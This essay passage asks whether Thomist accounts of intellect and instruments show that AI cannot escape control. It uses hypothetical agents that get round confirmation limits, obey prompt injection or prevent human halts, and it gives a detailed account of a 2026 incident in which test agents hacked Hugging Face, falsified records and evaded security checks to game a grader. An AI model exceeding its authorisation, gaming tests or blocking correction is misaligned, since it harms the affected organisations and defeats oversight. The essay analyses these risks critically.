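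Anyone who wants to argue that AI's abilities are limited therefore needs another reason. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith offer one in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* singled out as a serious book-length case against AI doom. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system that mathematics can't model well enough for a computer to run. A Thomist may find this claim congenial, but it is about the limits of mathematical models and could be false even if Aquinas is right about the intellect.

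### Häggström's diagnosis of the encyclical

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks something like the capability version lies behind *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI* (2026), he praises much of the encyclical, including Leo's call for politics "capable of slowing things down" and his admission that even the designers of AI have only a limited understanding of how it works. But Häggström finds no discussion of the existential risk from a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose objectives conflict with what people want, and calls this omission "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document.

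Häggström looks for the cause in paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI understands what it produces. Häggström calls this position "intelligence denial" and suggests that it "may not be such a huge conceptual leap" from there to assuming that AI will never be capable enough to challenge humanity's place at the top.

Häggström offers this as a conjecture: he writes that he *believes* the paragraph is the "best clue", and he cites no draft, adviser or interview that would show how Leo reasoned. Leo never states the further step. In the same paragraph he writes that AI systems often surpass human intelligence "in speed and computational capacity", which would be odd if he thought that imitations always fall short. The next sentence supports Häggström a little more. Leo adds there that this power "remains entirely tied to data processing", which could be a limit on what AI will ever do, but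 could equally describe what kind of power it is. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong*, another critique of the omission, notes that *Antiqua et Nova* did discuss catastrophic risk in 2025, although the Vatican denied there too that AI can think.

Häggström also sees some tension between paragraph 99, where Leo is confident about what AI lacks, and paragraph 98, where he warns that statements about AI go out of date quickly and that much about its inner workings remains unknown. Discoveries about those inner workings might undermine Leo's appeal to feelings and relationships, though none would undermine Ross's argument.

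### The secular critics

Häggström says the Pope's position is "essentially the same" as that of secular AI ethicists such as the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and leads to the same lack of concern about existential risk. Bender and Gebru helped popularize the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, which they say stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning.

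Häggström respects the denial more when it comes from Pope Leo than from secular critics. He thinks secular critics tend to argue that a system can't be intelligent if it merely predicts the next word or multiplies matrices. He objects that the human brain is merely atoms bumping into each other, yet intelligence emerges from it. Leo can reject this counterexample because he believes people also have immortal souls. Häggström thinks Leo is mistaken about souls but calls his worldview coherent.

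Leo's appeal to the soul supports his claim only as far as it concerns understanding. Even if human thought needs a soul and a language model has nothing but matrices, whether multiplying matrices can produce a plan that works remains an open question. Like the secular critics, Leo cannot get from "it's only calculation" to "it will never outmanoeuvre us" without evidence about what calculation can do.

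The comparison also makes Thomism look less important as a cause. If Bender and Gebru set existential risk aside without relying on Aquinas, his account of the intellect evidently isn't needed to do so. These critics don't think AI is safe, either. Bender and Gebru warned about bias, energy use and readers who mistake fluent text for meaning. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2024) calls it a "category mistake" to attribute thought to programs, and in the same passage grants that faster and more complex computation has potential dangers, which arise "from neither sentience nor intelligence". Denying that AI understands seems to influence which dangers these writers look for more than whether they look for any.

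### Catholics who state the inference

Few Catholic authors state either version outright. Gonçalo Costa comes closest in The Respectable Thomist's *Mind-like Machinery and Godlike Mind*. He concludes that real artificial intelligence "can never exist; and, if it did, it would never wipe out ...".

Costa reasons that the will follows the intellect. He thinks films such as *The Terminator* get this backwards by giving machines arbitrary desires and having them use reason only to carry those desires out. In his view, a truly superior intellect would see that exterminating humanity is evil, and so would not do it. But Aquinas believed that the demons are fallen angels who chose evil despite having intellects far better than ours.

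Costa's argument has a larger gap. It reassures him about a machine he considers impossible, but he has little to offer about the ones that exist. He calls these "Artificial Stupidity" and writes of the "sociopathic blindness" of silicon. If a powerful system can't recognize that killing people is wrong, that seems to be a reason to worry about it.

Augros holds the first two premises of the motive version in their strongest form and writes that AI "remains a tool, and we remain its users". But he denies that Catholic teaching plays down AI's practical significance. A simulated mind can have real effects "for good or ill", he writes, just as a thermostat turns on the heating without feeling cold. This point is close to Russell's reply to Searle.

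Feser wrote that the intelligence is "all in the designers and users of the computer" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019). That sentence would suit the misuse-only view, but he was writing about intelligence and made no claim there about danger. He opens his 2019 review of Gary Smith's book *The AI Delusion* by allowing that AI "may prove more dangerous as it advances" (RealClearBooks version, titled *Computer Pseudoscience*). He ends the review, in City Journal, by endorsing Smith's view that the real danger is that machines "will always remain infinitely dumber" than us. Feser thus argues from no understanding to *more* danger, at least when people trust the output.

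The bluntest dismissal comes from outside the Catholic press. Mind Matters (2025), a Discovery Institute site, calls the fear that AI will develop a mind with harmful goals "a pipe dream." Someone could agree and still fear AI that has no mind.

Several Catholics reject the capability version of the argument. Larrey accepts Searle's view of understanding but argues that machine intelligence will exceed ours "in significant ways", though he expects people and machines to collaborate. RealClearReligion's *What Would Thomas Aquinas Make of AI?* (2025) quotes the theologian Thomas Marschler, who speaks of machines that solve problems much as intelligent people do or even surpass them. A *Crisis Magazine* essay, which Kritik Bakış reposted as *The Catholic Artificial Intelligence Moment* (2025), denies that AI has a soul but warns Catholics against underestimating it. Its author thinks AI will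 probably one day do whatever people claim it never will, and do it better than humans.

A change of subject is more common than either inference. In *Integral Intelligence* (2026), Lukas Spranger, who describes himself as a Catholic AI expert, writes that the "real risk" is that we agree to become like machines. He doesn't argue that machines can't escape control, but calling this the real risk may lead readers to stop thinking about the others. This section covers only a handful of authors, and people often leave such assumptions unstated, so Catholics may draw the inference more often than they state it in print.

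### What a Thomist has to accept

Thomists must accept the first two premises of the motive version, and also the third if "ends of its own" means ends that a thing grasps and chooses. They need not accept the fourth, which is false on that reading, or the claim that imitations of intelligence always achieve less than the real thing. Aquinas's arguments are about what kind of power understanding is, and they set no limit on what something without that power can cause.

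Aquinas gives Thomists a reason to reject the fourth premise. In Question 2 of the *Summa Theologiae*, he observes that things without knowledge regularly act for an end, and he argues that God directs them as an archer directs an arrow at a target. Applied to AI, the comparison suggests that a system's ends come from the people who made it, as the misuse-only view requires. But like an archer who mistakes his target and can't call back the arrow, those people could give a system the wrong end and be unable to stop it after release.

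## Whether a mindless instrument can escape its user's control

Catholic writers often call AI a tool, and many mean this to be reassuring. In *Yes, AI Is a Tool, but It Is So Much More* (2026), the theologian Christopher Reilly quotes Pope Leo's remark that AI is "above all else a tool" and the roboticist Rodney Brooks's claim that it is "a tool, not a threat". Reilly objects that Brooks gives no reason to think a tool can't be a threat.

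Thomists now apply Aquinas's detailed theory of tools, which he called instruments, to AI. Hernandez Sanchez (2026) argues that human beings are the principal cause of the common good, and that AI can serve as an instrument under their direction. He calls this the best scenario and says that in the worst one, AI may get in the way of our own agency. So he doesn't assume that something made as an instrument will always behave as one.

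### Axes, servants and clocks

Aquinas worked out much of his theory of instruments to explain the sacraments. Catholics believe that baptism gives a person grace, and he had to explain how water could contribute to that. Some theologians thought that the water does nothing, and compared it to a lead coin that earns its bearer a hundred pounds only because the king has ordered the payment. Aquinas rejects the comparison in Question 62 of the third part of the *Summa*, *The sacraments' principal effect, which is grace*. The coin is only a sign of what the king wants, whereas Aquinas thinks the water helps to cause grace.

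He explains this by distinguishing principal from instrumental causes. A principal cause works by its own form, which is whatever makes it the kind of thing it is, and its effect resembles it. Fire, for example, is hot and makes other things hot. An instrument works because a principal cause moves it. When a carpenter makes a couch with an axe, the couch resembles the design in the carpenter's mind, not the axe.

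The axe still does something of its own. Aquinas says that an instrument has two actions. The axe cuts because it is sharp, and it makes a couch because the carpenter is using it. It can make the couch only by cutting, though it can also cut without making one. The axe has the power to make couches only while the carpenter swings it, but it stays sharp after he puts it down.

Servants and priests are also instruments, but animate ones. In New Advent's text of Question 64, Aquinas explains that an inanimate instrument has no intention, and that the motion its user gives it takes the place of one. An animate instrument also moves himself, so he has to intend to do what his principal wants. A priest who pours the water as a joke lacks that intention, so he doesn't baptise anyone. But if a servant delivers his master's alms for a wicked reason of his own, only the servant's action is bad, and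 the master's gift is still good.

Aquinas also knew of machines that run without anyone operating them. In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, he compares clocks and engines to an archer's arrow and writes that they move in an orderly way because human skill arranged them.

The Anglican theologian Andrew Davison has applied this theory to machine learning at length. In *Tools are for the worker* (2024), he defines an instrument partly as something that acts only because an agent moves it. He doesn't think this belittles instruments, since we can do things with them that we can't do without them. In Christ Church, Oxford's interview *AI meets theology*, he says of instruments that "they don't act; we act with them", although he grants that in a sense the chisel produces the statue.

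### What control would mean

Aquinas's example of the couch suggests what it means to control an instrument. The carpenter controls the axe if its cuts follow his design because he is moving it. He can also stop the axe whenever he likes by ceasing to move it.

Calling AI an instrument doesn't show that it can't get out of control, even if an instrument is by definition something that acts only as its user moves it. That definition describes what a thing does while someone is using it. An axe that slips from a carpenter's hand and lands on his foot is no longer working as his instrument, but it can still cut him.

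Aquinas cared most about the case in which God uses an instrument, such as the water of baptism, to cause grace. On his view, God is the principal cause, knows the water completely, and never stops attending to it or acting through it. A human user may stop doing both, and may know very little about the instrument.

### A week alone

Suppose Marta runs a food bank. On Monday she gives an AI agent access to the food bank's email account and €20,000, and asks it to get as many meals as possible into the warehouse by the following Monday. Then she goes to the mountains for a week without her phone. The agent works in a loop that needs no human input. A language model proposes a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step.

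The agent's own form may produce effects that Marta never directed. Language models produce persuasive text much as axes cut, and a carpenter avoids accidents by watching where the edge goes. Marta wants food and has given no instruction about donors. Donations buy food, so on Monday the agent emails all 4,000 past donors. The first message brings in €3,000, and the agent sends another on Tuesday and two more on Wednesday. By Thursday, 600 people have asked the food bank never to write to them again.

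The AI agent may also be defective. In Question 49 of the first part, Aquinas traces bad action to a defect in the principal agent or in the instrument. A small child walks badly because it lacks strength, and a lame man because his leg is impaired. The *Summa* passages on instruments indexed by the online library IntraText include a similar remark, that even a good principal agent produces an imperfect effect with an instrument in poor condition. In Marta's case, the AI agent finds tinned carrots at €0.80 a tin and treats this as the price of a carton of 24. It orders 500 cartons at an expected total of €400, but the bill comes to €9,600. Her instruction was not at fault. A user can tell that an axe is blunt because it cuts badly, but the AI agent works as smoothly after this mistake as before it.

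Marta does nothing more after Monday, but the agent keeps working. On Wednesday a supermarket donates eight tonnes of food, which fills the warehouse. Marta would stop buying at once, but the agent keeps ordering because its instruction is to get as many meals as possible.

Aquinas allows that an intention can outlast attention. If a priest begins a baptism meaning to do what the Church does, and his mind then wanders, the baptism is valid because of his original intention. A Thomist could say that Marta's intention covers the week in the same way and makes the purchases hers. That may be right, but the priest is still pouring the water himself and would notice if the baby began to choke, so the comparison does not show that Marta kept control of the purchases.

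Elsewhere Aquinas writes that the archer is still moving the arrow for as long as it keeps the force he gave it. A Thomist could therefore say that Marta is still moving the agent on Sunday. But an arrow loses its force within seconds, while the software feeds Marta's instruction back to the model at every step, so the instruction has as much effect at the end of the week as at the beginning. An instruction that stays in effect longer leaves more time for circumstances to change after anyone last thought about it.

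Finally, Marta may not know what kind of instrument she has. On Friday the wholesaler's website refuses any order above €5,000 unless a person confirms it by phone. The agent splits a €9,000 order in two. It had never occurred to Marta to forbid this. A carpenter can look at an axe and tell what it will do to a plank. Marta can't predict the agent's behavior by inspecting it, and even the engineers who trained it couldn't have told her what it would do at every obstacle.

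*Aquinas on Whether Guns Kill People*, an essay on gun control, argues that the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" depends on a mistaken view of instrumental causation. It mentions the case of a Minnesota police officer who killed 20-year-old Daunte Wright after drawing her gun instead of her taser. She intended to stun him, but the gun's effect was lethal. The view that AI is dangerous only when misused resembles the slogan and has the same trouble with cases in which the user intended something else.

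Marta regains control fairly easily by coming home and revoking the agent's access, though she spends a bad month apologising to donors. Her week is therefore not yet a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. It would be one if the agent had also changed the passwords after a phishing warning, copied itself to servers she had never heard of, and carried on trading from there. Nothing in Aquinas's account of instruments rules this out, because the agent's form would enable it to copy files and change passwords as sharpness enables the axe to cut. Only testing can show whether an agent can do these things well enough to shut people out.

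### Which kind of instrument an agent is

Thomists hold that an AI agent has neither life nor will, so it seems to be an instrument like an axe. But an axe lies still when nobody is holding it, whereas the Vatican accepts in *Antiqua et Nova* that AI can "make certain choices autonomously" and find solutions that its programmers didn't foresee.

Aquinas would have objected to the word "choices". He discusses a hound that chases a stag to a crossroads, sniffs at two of the roads, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing, as if it had reasoned by elimination. He denies that the hound reasons or chooses, because animals of the same kind always act in the same way. He attributes its behavior to an orderly natural inclination that comes from God.

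An AI agent given the same task twice may go about it differently, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A Thomist can answer that dice vary too, and nobody thinks dice choose. This is a good answer, but it means variable behaviour can't show whether an instrument has a will.

In *On Truth*, Aquinas distinguishes a strict from a broad sense of "instrument". In the strict sense, the user gives the instrument no source of motion of its own, as with a carpenter's saw. In the broad sense, an instrument is anything that moves something else while being moved itself, even if it has its own source of motion. The agent fits the broad sense better, since its makers gave it a way of generating its own next step. But Aquinas counts the human mind as an instrument in this broad sense, with God as its mover, and human beings often disobey God. A Thomist can therefore still call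 the agent an instrument, but this gives little assurance that it will do what its user wants.

The axe and the servant differ in what keeps them under the user's control. The axe stops when the carpenter's hand stops. The servant can work alone for a week, but Aquinas says that he subjects himself to his principal by his own intention. If the warehouse fills up on Wednesday, a loyal servant will ask himself what Marta would want and stop buying. An AI agent can also work alone, but on the Thomist view it has no intention by which to subject itself to anyone. This gives Thomists a reason of their own to worry about leaving it unattended.

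They could correctly answer that something without a will can't plot against its master out of greed or resentment, as a servant might, which removes one danger. Engineers also try to make up for the missing loyalty by training models to follow instructions and to ask before taking drastic steps. But Marta's control then depends on how well that training worked, which she can't learn from the Thomist distinction between kinds of instrument.

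Aquinas describes an instrument that has no intellect and can resist its user. In Question 56 of the first half of the second part of the Summa Theologiae, he compares reason and the passions to a craftsman and his tool, and says that the work succeeds only if both are in good order. He writes that reason rules the hands and feet as a master rules slaves, but rules anger and desire as a king rules free people, who can oppose him. Software has no anger or appetites, but the example shows that for Aquinas an instrument can resist reason without having reason itself.

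### Cultivated rather than built

Pope Leo warns in paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that much about AI's inner workings remains unknown, which suggests that Marta's ignorance of her agent isn't simply her own fault and that an expert might not be able to correct it. He writes in the same paragraph that modern AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'". *Commonweal* magazine explains that developers create a structure on which the system grows, as a farmer prepares the soil but doesn't manufacture the fruit.

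This is a fair description of the model at the centre of the agent. Engineers write a training program and choose the data. The program then adjusts billions of weights, a little at a time, so that the model's outputs score better. Nobody has a plan of the finished weights in mind the way a carpenter has a plan of a couch. Researchers can trace some processes inside a trained model, so the ignorance Leo describes isn't total and may shrink.

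Programmers wrote much of the software around the model and know how it works, including the €20,000 spending limit, the record of every email sent and the setting that lets Marta revoke access. As long as people can control agents whose models they don't understand, it will probably be largely because of these parts.

In Question 117 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas contrasts building with healing, an art that helps nature along. A house gets its form entirely from the builder's art, but a sick body can recover by itself, and a doctor helps by providing medicine and food that its nature uses. The body's nature is therefore the principal cause of recovery, and the doctor is an assistant. If AI systems are cultivated, their developers resemble the doctor in some respects, which makes it harder to say that everything in the system comes from a human principal cause.

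The comparison with medicine also offers some reassurance. Doctors set bones and farmers grew wheat for thousands of years without knowing what a cell was. People can control things they don't understand if those things behave regularly and mistakes show up while they are still small.

But the doctor has an advantage that AI developers lack, because a body already tends towards health. A neural network tends towards nothing useful before training, and afterwards it has whatever tendencies went along with a high score. Training is more like breeding. People who bred bulldogs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders can at least see and hear the problem in each litter, whereas a bad tendency in Marta's agent might stay hidden until a situation arises that never came up in training, such as a full warehouse while its user is away.

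### Borrowed ends

A Thomist can grant all of this and reply that the agent's ends still come from someone else, as an arrow's come from the archer. Aquinas allows that such a thing "intends" its end, but only in the sense that something else moves it toward that end (Summa Theologiae, first half of the second part, Question 12, CCEL text). Davison likewise concludes that tools are means that people should use for human ends. On this view the agent can't be Marta's rival, because it has no purposes of its own that could conflict with hers.

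The reply is about where an instrument's ends come from, but control depends on whether anyone can still direct or stop the instrument. A land mine has no ends of its own, and its purpose comes entirely from the army that lays it. Thirty years later, that army may no longer exist and nobody controls the mine, but it can still blow up a farmer's tractor.

Marta's agent can also borrow an end from someone else. Suppose a fraudster hides an instruction on a web page for any agent that reads it to send payments to his account, which engineers call prompt injection. If Marta's agent obeys, it is still an instrument carrying out a human purpose, as the theory requires, but the purpose is now the fraudster's, and Marta has lost control of the agent to him.

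Some tendencies may not come from anyone's purpose. Suppose the agent splits large orders, though no engineer wanted it to, because models that found ways around confirmation steps during training finished more tasks and got better scores. A Thomist might call this tendency an accident, since Aquinas writes that what is unintentional "happens by chance". But Aquinas also follows Aristotle in thinking that chance events are exceptions, and this tendency would appear in every copy of the model, week after week.

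The Thomist would do better to say that the engineers caused the tendency without meaning to, as breeders caused the bulldog's breathing problems. The agent's end is then borrowed only in a very weak sense, from people who don't know they supplied it and can't remove it until someone discovers it.

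## How optimisation without understanding can end in catastrophe

Marta's agent ordered €9,600 worth of carrots because it misread a price, a mistake a better agent would not have made. But Aquinas thought that things do harm through their strength as well as their defects, which is a reason to doubt that the danger will shrink as AI improves.

### Fire and water

Aquinas makes the point in *Whether good can be the cause of evil*, an article in Question 49 of the first part of the *Summa Theologiae*. Just after his examples of the weak child and the lame man, he considers what fire does to water. Like Aristotle, he believed that fire, air and water are elements and that one can turn into another. On this view, fire gives its own form to whatever it acts on, so the water stops being water. The stronger the fire, he writes, "the more perfectly does it corrupt the contrary". The water perishes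 because the fire is working well, not because the fire has a defect.

Aquinas holds that fire aims only at spreading its own form, though this necessarily destroys water. He calls fire an "accidental" cause of the water's loss because fire doesn't aim at it, so an accidental effect in this sense can still occur every time. This account fits the habit of splitting large orders better than his remarks about chance do, since every copy of Marta's agent would share that habit.

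Later in the same question, *The Cause of Evil*, Aquinas criticises people who would call fire evil by nature because it had burned down a poor man's house. He thinks we should judge a thing's nature by what it is in itself and by its place in the universe, not by the harm it does to someone in particular. A Thomist can similarly say that an AI system that ruins people needn't be wicked or even faulty, but the harm to those people is still real.

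For Aquinas, a powerful agent does harm when what it brings about excludes something else that people need. Not every powerful thing is dangerous, since a stronger fire under a pot can simply cook the soup faster. For AI, the question is how often this harm occurs when software optimises, selecting from many possible actions those that score highest on some measure.

### The wolf and the sheep

Aquinas's account of fire leaves open whether getting round obstacles takes understanding, because fire doesn't look for a bridge when it reaches a river. His account of animals shows that he thought it could be done without understanding.

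In *Whether the interior senses are suitably distinguished*, from Question 78, Aquinas discusses a sheep that runs away from a wolf. The sheep runs because it perceives the wolf as an enemy, not because it dislikes the wolf's colour or shape, and eyes alone can't register that something is an enemy. He concludes that animals have a further power, the estimative power. He also uses it to explain nest-building, since a bird collects straw because it is useful, not because it gives pleasure. Aquinas Online's *Estimative Sense* equates this power with instinct and adds that an animal can recognise a danger that has never harmed it.

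On the Thomist account, a sheep responds to a particular wolf without any concept of wolves. A wolf with no concept of sheep can likewise follow one through a wood, turn when it turns and cut off its escape. So Thomists already accept that something can hunt and kill effectively without understanding anything.

Thomists may object that a wolf really does perceive the sheep and want it. In *The Specific Powers of the Soul*, Aquinas distinguishes an animal's appetite, which follows from something it has perceived, from a natural appetite, which is just an inclination a thing has by its nature. If AI perceives nothing, it is more like fire, which has only a natural appetite, than like a wolf.

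That is a fair objection. Fire destroys without perceiving, and the wolf pursues without concepts, but neither is an example of pursuit without perception. A heat-seeking missile is an example, because it can follow an aircraft that turns to escape, and no Thomist would say that it sees the aircraft or wants to hit it. We have to study machines to find out how far they can take this kind of pursuit.

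### A hospital waiting list

Suppose a hospital lets a scheduling program manage its waiting list, and the program scores each plan by how many names it removes in a week. Treating patients with the present staff removes 40 names, hiring more surgeons removes 55, and striking off everyone who fails to answer one letter removes 400.

The program removes people from the waiting list. Some of them have recovered or died, but many still need an operation and never saw the letter because it went to an old address.

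A weaker program that could only compare staffing plans would have hired the surgeons. The stronger program did more harm because it searched more widely, and it made no mistake by its own measure. Like Aquinas's fire, it caused harm as a by-product of its effect, since it shortened the list and the patients lost their operations as a result.

A Thomist could answer that there was a defect in the measure the hospital chose. That is true, and the hospital can correct it by counting operations instead of names, so that striking people off scores nothing. But a program scored on operations will schedule twenty quick cataract operations ahead of three hip replacements. The hospital can correct that too, once someone notices. Each correction deals with a shortcut that people have thought of, and a stronger program will find more shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

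The same scoring can also favour plans that stop people from interfering. Suppose the finance director may cancel the new surgeons' jobs at next week's budget meeting. The program puts the chance of this at 10 per cent, and a cancelled plan removes no names. To get the plan's expected score, the program multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds the results:

0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 0 = 49.5

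Now suppose the program can sign the surgeons' contracts the day before the meeting, after which nobody can cancel them. That plan scores 55, so the program selects it. It would select it even if the rush made the hiring slightly less efficient, as long as the loss was less than 5.5 names a week.

People are more likely to halt the plan to strike patients off. If the chance is 50 per cent, the scores look like this:

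| Plan | Names removed if it goes ahead | Chance of a halt | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat patients with present staff | 40 | 0% | 40 |
| Hire surgeons | 55 | 10% | 49.5 |
| Hire surgeons and prevent a halt | 55 | 0% | 55 |
| Strike people off | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Strike people off and prevent a halt | 400 | 0% | 400 |

If a plan would score S and there is a chance p that someone halts it, its expected score is (1 − p)S, so preventing the halt can raise the expected score by up to pS. This maximum gain is 5.5 names a week for hiring surgeons and 200 for striking people off. Among plans with equal scores, the program therefore gains most by bypassing people on the plans they are most likely to halt.

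Russell's reply to Searle relied on this kind of comparison. The program compares 55 with 49.5, which involves no desire and no fear of the finance director.

The result depends on what the program can do. If it only ranked plans for a manager to approve, the manager would reject the plan to strike people off. Engineers could also credit every halted plan with the score it would otherwise have earned, so that hiring surgeons scored 55 whether or not the director cancelled it. Signing early would then not raise the score. This change is fairly easy to make when somebody has written the scoring rule down, but much harder with a language model, whose tendencies come from training.

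### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It draws on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the text that the agents generated before they acted. Engineers call this text "chain of thought". A Thomist won't accept the name, but can still use the text as a record of what the system produced.

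The test, called ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

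OpenAI meant to keep them apart and, in this test, off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for each other. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task without solving it. But they wrongly inferred from a published description of the test that the grader would also check how they had obtained the data. They went into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the grader. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI puts it.

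This resembles the waiting list. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill but scored the agents on retrieving data, and the agents looked for any route to a passing score. OpenAI calls their actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

The wolf is a closer comparison than Aquinas's fire, though. Fire destroys water as a side effect, whereas the wolf kills the sheep in order to eat it, and the agents broke into Hugging Face as a step towards the goal. Unlike fire, the agents also tried another approach when one failed, and they divided the work among themselves.

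Some readers will take this as evidence that the agents understood what they were doing. A Thomist who accepts Ross's argument can still deny that they did, but then has to accept that hundreds of machines can coordinate an attack on a company without understanding anything.

The agents often wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human. If Thomists are right, the agent that wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds did not know this, as a person writing the same words would, and its words gave no assurance that it would stop.

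The evidence doesn't suggest that the agents valued their own survival. Several deliberately ended or crashed their own runs to give the others information about the grader. When they lost access to Hugging Face, some of the agents still running told the others or waited for the service to return. So they did not behave much like the program that signs contracts early to avoid a halt. The closest they came was frequently looking for ways round automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. At least 96 transcripts also contain records that the agents had falsified. These were small, obvious tests, and where the agents explained them, the purpose was to fool the grader.

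The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors. The counts of messages and agents are fairly solid, but the findings about motives are less reliable. For example, an AI classified 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as showing an interest in the grader, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely.

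A sceptic might say that this was a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off, so we can learn little from it about ordinary use. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise systems on this test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT. However, this is OpenAI's own measurement, and the outside investigators had no mandate to assess safeguards.

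But similar behaviour had already appeared in training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, as OpenAI recounts, an agent working on a spreadsheet task that linked to files it couldn't open tried and failed to break through to the internet. Four days later another agent, which needed a protein database, left a note asking other agents to upload the file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet without permission, and a month later they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. From 13 to 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, they broke further into OpenAI's systems. Whether a task was impossible seems to have mattered more than whether it involved hacking.

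### From a break-in to a global catastrophe

None of these events was a catastrophe. OpenAI says they didn't affect its customers' data or its products. They also weren't a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because OpenAI could end the agents' runs and began doing so once it realised what was happening. But for more than a week, OpenAI didn't know that it needed to end them.

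The incidents are evidence that AI systems can tend to act beyond their authorisation. For this tendency to cause a global catastrophe, a system would also have to be capable of overcoming organised human resistance and have access to things that matter to the whole world, and people would have to fail to correct it in time.

A sceptic about capability can point out how badly the July agents did. OpenAI gave some of them enormous computing budgets, and they spent days solving a problem that didn't exist. They overwrote each other's work and claimed to find patterns in system resets where there were none. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered. Defeating governments would also be harder than breaking into a company, because governments can cut power, seize data centres and send police. An AI would have to keep its computers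 running through all of that, and the July reports don't show that any system could.

A defender of the worry might reply that the clumsiness alone shouldn't carry much weight, since armies and companies are clumsy too. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, even with much more time. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. This supports the view that AI-run attacks will become more common and more serious, but it doesn't show that they will grow into something that could end civilisation. That conclusion requires extrapolating from capability trends that may not continue.

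The sceptic can say that people supplied nearly all of the access. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let them share a service for installing software. Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the public internet. Hospitals can refuse to let a program strike off patients, and governments can keep AI away from nuclear weapons and water supplies. Even a very capable AI may be unable to do irreparable damage if people keep the most dangerous systems out of its reach.

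Good policies on access would help. But OpenAI had a policy and had tested the barriers meant to enforce it, and the agents still got through because of flaws nobody knew about. Withholding access also makes a program less useful. The hospital bought its program to save work, and it saves much less if a manager has to check every name. Competitors will be tempted to check less often.

The sceptic's strongest argument is probably that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and that people will learn from the small failures, as they did with aircraft. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July, two days after the main break-in began. OpenAI later quarantined the model chiefly responsible and paused part of its training of new models. It says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The agents also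 rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and honest records make mistakes easier to find.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had noticed the agents' messages in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI repaired the affected service on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new way to exchange messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

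Human correction was not the main reason the attack ended. Many of the agents, including its main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know why. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

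A catastrophe requires capability, access and failed correction together, so it is less likely than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will become capable enough, a 50 per cent chance that such a system would get the access it needed, and a 10 per cent chance that people would then fail to correct it. The chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The 10 per cent is easy to misjudge. It must be the chance of failing to correct a system that already has the capability and the access. Our record of stopping today's agents is weak evidence for that number, because a system able to overcome organised resistance would be much harder to stop.

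## How Thomist ethics weighs a catastrophe nobody intended

For Aquinas, the fact that a harm was unintended or unlikely excuses a person only under certain conditions. He discusses these two excuses in passages about a dangerous ox, a careless hunter and the limits of prudence. A Thomist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent might offer both as reasons to focus on poverty instead.

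### The ox that was known to gore

In *Whether the consequences of the external action increase its goodness or malice*, an article in the first half of the second part of the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that foreseen harm makes an act worse, since someone who sees that many evils may follow and goes ahead anyway shows a more disordered will. Unforeseen harm also makes the act worse if it follows from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if it follows "by accident and seldom."

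One of Aquinas's examples is a law in Exodus about an ox that habitually gores. If people warn the owner, he fails to shut the ox in, and it kills someone, the law condemns both the owner and the ox to death. Aquinas explains the penalty by saying that such a death follows from the nature of the cause and that the law presumes the owner foresaw it. The owner didn't want anyone to die, and on Aquinas's view the ox has no intellect, but neither fact excuses him.

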